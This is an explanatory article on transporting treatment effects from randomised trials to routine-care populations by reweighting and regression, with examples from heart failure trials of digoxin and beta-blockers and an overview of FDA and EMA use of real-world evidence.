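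Fan and colleagues cite two studies of invasive treatment in older people who had had a heart attack. The first, published in 2020, estimated the treatment's effect from routine hospital data. A randomised trial of the same question followed in 2024, and its findings differed.

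## Combining trial evidence with routine records

Researchers can take a drug's effect from a trial and use records only to describe the patients who need treatment. Statisticians call this transporting the effect. The calculation applies the position of bodies such as NICE that trials should measure what treatments do and records should describe patients.

### Reweighting a trial

Suppose a trial enrols 1,000 people, 800 of them under 75. The drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by 6 percentage points in this group, but by only 2 points among the 200 people who are 75 or older. Records from ordinary care include a much older mix of patients.

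| | Under 75 | Over 75 | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit in the trial | 6 points | 2 points | |
| Share of trial participants | 80% | 20% | 5.2 points |
| Share of patients in ordinary care | 40% | 60% | 3.6 points |
| Weight for each participant | 0.5 | 3 | |

Each age group's weight is its share of ordinary care divided by its share of the trial, as in the correction for covariate shift. The 800 younger participants count as 400 people and the 200 older ones as 600, so the average benefit falls from 5.2 points to 3.6 (0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 2). Doctors would have to treat 28 people to prevent one heart attack, instead of 19. The comparison stays fair because people of the same age get the same weight whether they were randomly assigned to the drug or the placebo.

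A dozen characteristics produce too many combinations to count the patients in each. Researchers instead put trial participants and patients from the records into one dataset and fit a model for the probability *p* that a person with given characteristics came from the trial. Each trial participant's weight is (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*. In the example, combining the 1,000 participants with 1,000 patients from the records gives 800 people over 75, of whom 200 came from the trial. For people over 75, *p* is therefore 0.25 and the weight is 3, as before.

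Weighting reduces precision. For estimating an average, the weighted trial provides only about as much information as 500 equally weighted people. Wei, Phillippo and colleagues (2023), in *Transportability of two heart failure trials to a disease registry*, describe a much worse case, in which 5 trial participants resemble 500 registry patients. Each participant would get a raw weight of 100, so a single unexpected death among them could shift the result.

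The main alternative is to use the trial data to fit a regression of how the treatment effect varies with patients' characteristics. Researchers then apply this regression to each patient in the records.

### What the calculation assumes

Weighting works only if every relevant kind of patient appears in the trial. If the trial had enrolled nobody over 75, no weight could make up for the missing patients. The researchers would know only that the average benefit is 2.4 points plus 0.6 times the unknown benefit in people over 75. The average would be 6 points if people over 75 benefit as much as younger people, 2.4 if they don't benefit at all, and zero if the drug raises their risk by 4 points.

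A regression can still produce an estimate by extending the trend among younger participants, but the trial can't show whether that trend continues at older ages. Weighting at least makes the lack of older participants obvious.

Both sources also have to record the characteristics that change the effect. Suppose that among people over 75 the drug lowers the risk by 3 points in fit people and raises it by 1 point in frail ones. Three-quarters of the trial's older participants were fit, which gives the average of 2 points. In ordinary care only a quarter are fit, so the true average benefit for older patients is zero, and the benefit for all patients is 2.4 points rather than the 3.6 that weighting by age alone gives. The researchers could correct this only if both the trial and the records measured frailty.

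Finally, the treatment has to be the same in the trial and in routine care. Trial staff may adjust doses more carefully than a busy clinic does, and patients may take their tablets more reliably when staff count them. Weights for age and kidney function don't correct for these differences.

These assumptions are strong, but Wei and colleagues point out that doctors usually make a stronger one. When they apply a trial's relative effect unchanged to every patient, they assume that no patient characteristic, measured or unmeasured, alters it.

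### Two heart failure trials in Scotland

Wei and colleagues transported the results of two trials to 8,012 patients in a Scottish heart failure registry. DIG, the main trial of digoxin, was published in 1997 and compared the drug with placebo in 6,800 people. COMET compared two beta-blockers, carvedilol and metoprolol, in 3,029 people. Registry patients were 73 years old on average, about ten years older than the trial participants, and had worse kidney function. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 favours digoxin over placebo, or carvedilol over metoprolol.

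| | Trial's own result | Weighted to the registry | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIG, death | 0.99 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| DIG, death or hospital admission from worsening heart failure | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| COMET, death | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| COMET, death or any hospital admission | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.08 |

For digoxin, both methods support the trial's conclusion that the drug prevents hospital admissions but not deaths. For COMET, one method suggests that carvedilol's advantage is larger in ordinary patients than in the trial, and the other that it is almost absent. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, so chance could explain the difference. Weighting raised the standard error for deaths in COMET from 0.06 to 0.24, which left the estimate about as precise as one from a trial one-sixteenth the size, or some 190 people.

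The digoxin result is less reassuring than it looks, because DIG was too small to measure how the effect varied between patients. Nearly all the estimates were compatible with no variation. The registry also had too little information on symptom grade and the heart's pumping strength for the researchers to include either.

The death rates suggest that the weighting left something out. The estimated risk of death on digoxin was 35% in the trial and 33% after weighting, but 43% in the regression, which takes its baseline risk from the registry. Weighting had therefore not made the trial's participants as ill as the registry's patients. This is a reason to take the relative effect from the trial and the baseline risk from records, as GRADE recommends.

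A later trial, DECISION, provides a rough check. It randomly assigned 1,001 Dutch patients, also 73 years old on average, to low-dose digoxin or placebo. AlphaGalileo reports a ratio of 0.76 for episodes of worsening heart failure (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.05). This is close to the weighted estimate of 0.73 that Wei and colleagues published three years earlier for a similar outcome. But the interval also includes the regression estimate of 0.84 and DIG's original result of 0.75, so DECISION can't show whether transporting the effect improved on using the DIG result unchanged.

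### The Swedish digoxin protocol

Beer, Fernandes and colleagues, a Swedish and French team, plan to apply the method to digoxin again and pair it with an emulation. Their protocol, *Effectiveness and safety of cardiac glycosides in HFrEF*, was posted in September 2026. They aim to estimate digoxin's effect on patients in SwedeHF, a national heart failure registry that held 130,011 people by January 2025 and covered about 60% of Swedes with heart failure in 2024.

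DIG's main trial enrolled only people with a regular heartbeat. The team will fit a model of digoxin's effect to the trial's individual data and use it to estimate the effect in Swedish patients who also have a regular heartbeat. That trial included no patients with atrial fibrillation, so for them the team will emulate a trial within the registry, comparing people whose doctors chose digoxin with people whose doctors did not. It will then average the two estimates, weighted by the size of each group. The main outcome is the difference in the risk of death or a first hospital admission for heart failure within three years.

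Under the protocol, the researchers will limit extreme weights and check whether the trial contains enough people like the Swedish patients. If it doesn't, they will restrict the main result to Swedish patients who have counterparts in the trial. In the emulation, they will use hospital admission for cancer as a negative control outcome. SwedeHF also records symptom grade and pumping strength, which were missing for most patients in the Oxford study that made digoxin look dangerous.

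The emulation is still weaker evidence than the trial because it includes people who were already taking digoxin as well as those who started it, and people who have taken a drug for years have already survived and tolerated it. The DIG trial also accepted earlier users, but it randomly assigned them to digoxin or placebo. The team will analyse earlier users separately.

Averaging could also hide a disagreement between the two parts. Suppose the transported effect is a 4-point fall in risk for 55% of patients, and confounding makes digoxin appear to raise the risk by 3 points in the other 45%. The combined result would be a 0.85-point fall, and readers might conclude that the drug hardly works. Beer and colleagues will report both parts as well as the average, which should reveal such a conflict.

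Changes in treatment since 1997 are harder to account for. SGLT-2 inhibitors became standard for heart failure in 2021, long after DIG ended. The team will compare patients registered before and after that change, but for the transported half this can show only the effect of a changed mix of patients, not whether digoxin works differently alongside a drug that no DIG participant took. The pooled analysis of DIG, DECISION and a third trial, DIGIT-HF, provides more direct evidence. It did not find a weaker effect in patients already on full modern treatment.

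DIGIT-HF tested digitoxin, a close relative of digoxin, and the Swedish team will transport its result too. The trial had 1,212 participants in Germany, Austria and Serbia, according to EMJ's *ESC 2025*. The team couldn't emulate the trial because digitoxin isn't sold in Sweden, so the records contain nobody who takes it. They can still transport the effect because that requires only that the trial tested the drug.

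The study has no results yet. Its entry in the European Medicines Agency (EMA) register, *Effectiveness and safety of cardiac glycosides in HFrEF* (2026), lists it as ongoing and contains only the protocol. When the researchers wrote the protocol, they had not yet obtained the data from either trial. If they can't get the data, they will carry out the rest of the study, which for digoxin would leave only the emulation.

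### Pretraining on records for use in a trial

A foundation model offers another way to combine the sources. Researchers pretrain it on millions of records, then fine-tune it to predict the trial's outcomes from each participant's medical history up to the day of random assignment. TRisk, the heart failure model, gives some idea of the benefit for prediction. When it was fine-tuned on 8,707 people in Boston, it did better than guessing only if it had first been trained on English records. Those people were hospital patients, not trial participants, but their number is close to the number in the DIG trial.

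Estimating a treatment effect this way needs more care. In the English records, people who started digoxin died far more often than those who didn't. A model pretrained on such records would bring that association into the trial analysis, and data from a few thousand participants might not be enough to remove it. A safer design uses the pretrained model only to summarise each participant's history before treatment, and estimates the treatment effect from the trial data alone.

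Even then, the model relies on the trial's participants to learn who benefits most. To measure the difference in effect between two halves of a trial as precisely as the overall effect, researchers need four times as many people. Pretraining might make better use of the participants, for example by identifying the frail ones from their medical histories. But if the trial enrolled nobody over 75, pretraining doesn't supply randomised evidence about that age group.

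### Sharpening a trial's estimate

Record-based predictions can also make a trial more precise without changing the effect it estimates. The model predicts each participant's outcome from information collected before the trial starts. Analysts subtract this prediction from the actual outcome, then compare the resulting differences across treatment groups. A common version of this method is prognostic covariate adjustment.

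Random assignment keeps a bad model from creating a false treatment effect. A model that underestimates risk in poor patients will do so about equally in both groups, because chance has spread those patients between them. Its predictions then add little precision to the estimate.

The gain depends on how much of the variation the model can predict. ReClaim's forecasts explained 37% of the variation in patients' next-year costs. If they did as well among trial participants, a trial that measured costs would need about 630 people to match the precision of 1,000 without the forecasts. The models described earlier explained at most 4% of the variation in how much schizophrenia symptoms improved, so a trial measuring that improvement would still need about 960 people. Trial participants also tend to be more alike than ordinary patients, which leaves less variation to predict.

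### Broader entry and pragmatic trials

Investigators can avoid much of the weighting by enrolling patients who resemble those in routine care. Trial Pathfinder and TrialTranslator suggest that looser entry rules would help with cancer drugs, though not for the frail patients who stay out for other reasons. From the digoxin trial DIG to the later DECISION, participants' average age rose from 64 to 73, and the share with atrial fibrillation rose from zero to 29%. DECISION needs no weights to match the Scottish registry on age, but women were still underrepresented, at 28% of participants compared with 39% of the registry's patients. With only 1,001 participants, the trial could neither confirm nor rule out a useful benefit.

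A pragmatic trial randomly assigns treatments to a broad group of patients and otherwise leaves their care largely unchanged. Randomization balances the treatment groups on average, and the broad enrollment reduces what Imai and colleagues call sample selection error. For example, TRANSFORM-HF compared two diuretics, torsemide and furosemide, in 2,859 people admitted to 60 American hospitals with heart failure. It found no overall difference in survival.

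In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Assess Treatment-Effect Heterogeneity in Pragmatic Cardiovascular Trials*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) then used an ensemble of decision trees with more than 50 characteristics to look for patients who did better on one of the drugs. Torsemide looked better for people without atrial fibrillation who had low levels of a blood marker of heart strain and had not taken this kind of diuretic before. Furosemide looked better for people with the opposite traits. Most of the subgroup estimates were inconclusive, including the one in favour of torsemide. Even a broad trial with nearly 3,000 people is small for this purpose, and a search across so many characteristics could turn up such a pattern by chance. Tong and colleagues present theirs as a hypothesis.

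Trials run inside routine care may also take their outcomes from routine records, which are incomplete. If the true risks of death are 20% and 16% and the records capture three-quarters of deaths in both groups, the measured risks will be 15% and 12%. The relative effect is still correct, but the measured absolute benefit falls from 4 percentage points to 3. The relative effect will also be wrong if the treatment changes what gets recorded. If a drug requires monthly blood tests, for example, doctors will find more kidney disease in the patients who take it.

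### What regulators accept

American law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, and the FDA applies the same legal standard to studies of records as to trials. In June 2026 it issued draft guidance that would make one persuasive trial with confirmatory evidence, rather than two trials, the normal route to approval. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's summary, *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the confirmatory evidence may include registry data or data on how a disease develops without treatment. The trial would have to enrol a broad population that represents American practice. The draft was open for comment until 22 September.

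Past decisions show more concretely what records can contribute. The FDA's *CDER Drug Approvals that Used Real-World Evidence* lists 13 of them. Jadhav (2026), in *How real-world data can inform drug development*, adds the case of palbociclib, a breast cancer drug. (Jadhav runs a company that sells health data.)

| Drug and year | What the records supplied | Main evidence beside them |
|---|---|---|
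| Palbociclib, 2019 | Treatment records and safety reports from men | Randomised trials in women |
| Tacrolimus, 2021 | The main study, from a lung transplant registry | Randomised trials in other transplants |
| Tocilizumab, 2022 | Deaths within 28 days | Random assignment in the same trial |
| Osilodrostat, 2025 | A French study, as confirmatory evidence | A trial in a closely related disease |
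| Emapalumab, 2025 | A comparison group from medical charts | 39 treated patients in two studies without a control group |

The FDA's decision on palbociclib for men with breast cancer is the closest example of transporting an effect to people whom the trials left out. Breast cancer is rare in men, and the FDA combined trial evidence from women with routine records of men. Reweighting the trial participants could not have estimated the effect in men, because the trials included none. The decision therefore rested partly on a judgement that the drug works in much the same way in both sexes.

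Records seldom play such a part in drug approvals. The FDA counts 35 drugs, biological products and vaccines since 2016 whose applications included evidence from them, compared with more than 250 medical devices. Eglovitch (2025), in *Study: FDA approved five drugs to treat rare diseases*, reports that records helped demonstrate effectiveness in five approvals in fiscal years 2020 to 2022, all for rare diseases. In the next two years, companies submitted 21 study plans that used such evidence, 18 of them mainly about safety, according to the FDA's *Real-World Evidence Submissions to the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research*. Thirteen of the plans used insurance claims, the kind of data ReClaim was trained on, but none of the drug applications decided in those years used them.

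In December 2025 the FDA stopped requiring identifiable data on individual patients for some device applications, and it said it would consider doing the same for drugs. This would let companies use large pooled databases, but it could also make errors harder to find, because a reviewer without patient-level data can't rerun the analysis with different adjustments. Morgan Lewis' *Awash in Data FDA Removes a Barrier in Real World Evidence Generation* (2026) notes that companies must still document in detail why their data suit the question, which may limit the effect of the change.

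The European Medicines Agency (EMA) uses evidence from records to complement trials, for questions that might otherwise be impractical to study (Becaris Publishing, *EMA's real-world evidence progress report highlights expanding role*). It also runs its own studies of routine data, with 59 in the year to February 2025, up 47.5% on the year before (EMA, *Use of real-world evidence in regulatory decisions*, 2025). In March 2026, its committee for human medicines adopted recommendations for judging the quality of such data (Walker, *EMA publishes final real-world data chapter*). The same month, the FDA adopted international guidance on planning and analysing studies of records. The guidance concentrates on drug safety, but the Federal Register (2026) notice states that its recommendations also apply to studies of effectiveness.

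### Whether the weaknesses add up

An estimate that combines two flawed sources can have the flaws of both, and how serious this is depends on what each source contributes. In the weighting example, the records supply only the shares of younger and older patients. If they show 60% of patients over 75 when the truth is 70%, the estimated benefit is 3.6 points instead of 3.2. However wrong the shares are, the estimate stays between 2 and 6 points, the effects measured in the trial's two groups. The error from confounding in an emulation has no such limit. Confounding is the most likely reason that beta-blockers, which reduce deaths in heart failure, looked useless or harmful in the Oxford study.

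The limit applies only to errors in the mix of patients. If the drug harms frail people and neither source identifies them, the true effect in a nursing home could lie outside the range. The records may also describe the wrong population. Weighting a trial to match insured Americans gives the effect in that group, and any target population drawn from records will underrepresent patients who seldom see a doctor.

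The objection is strongest when a study compares treated patients from one source with untreated patients from another, without random assignment. In 2025 the FDA approved doxecitine and doxribtimine, a combination for a rare inherited muscle disease, after a comparison of survival in 78 treated and 78 untreated patients. The researchers matched them only on the age range in which symptoms began. The treated patients came from a small trial, medical charts and an early-access programme, and the untreated ones from published cases and charts. If the treated patients had better breathing support, or had to survive long enough to reach a clinic that offered the drug, the comparison would overstate the drug's effect on survival. A very large effect could outweigh such differences, but a modest one could not, and most drugs for common diseases have modest effects.
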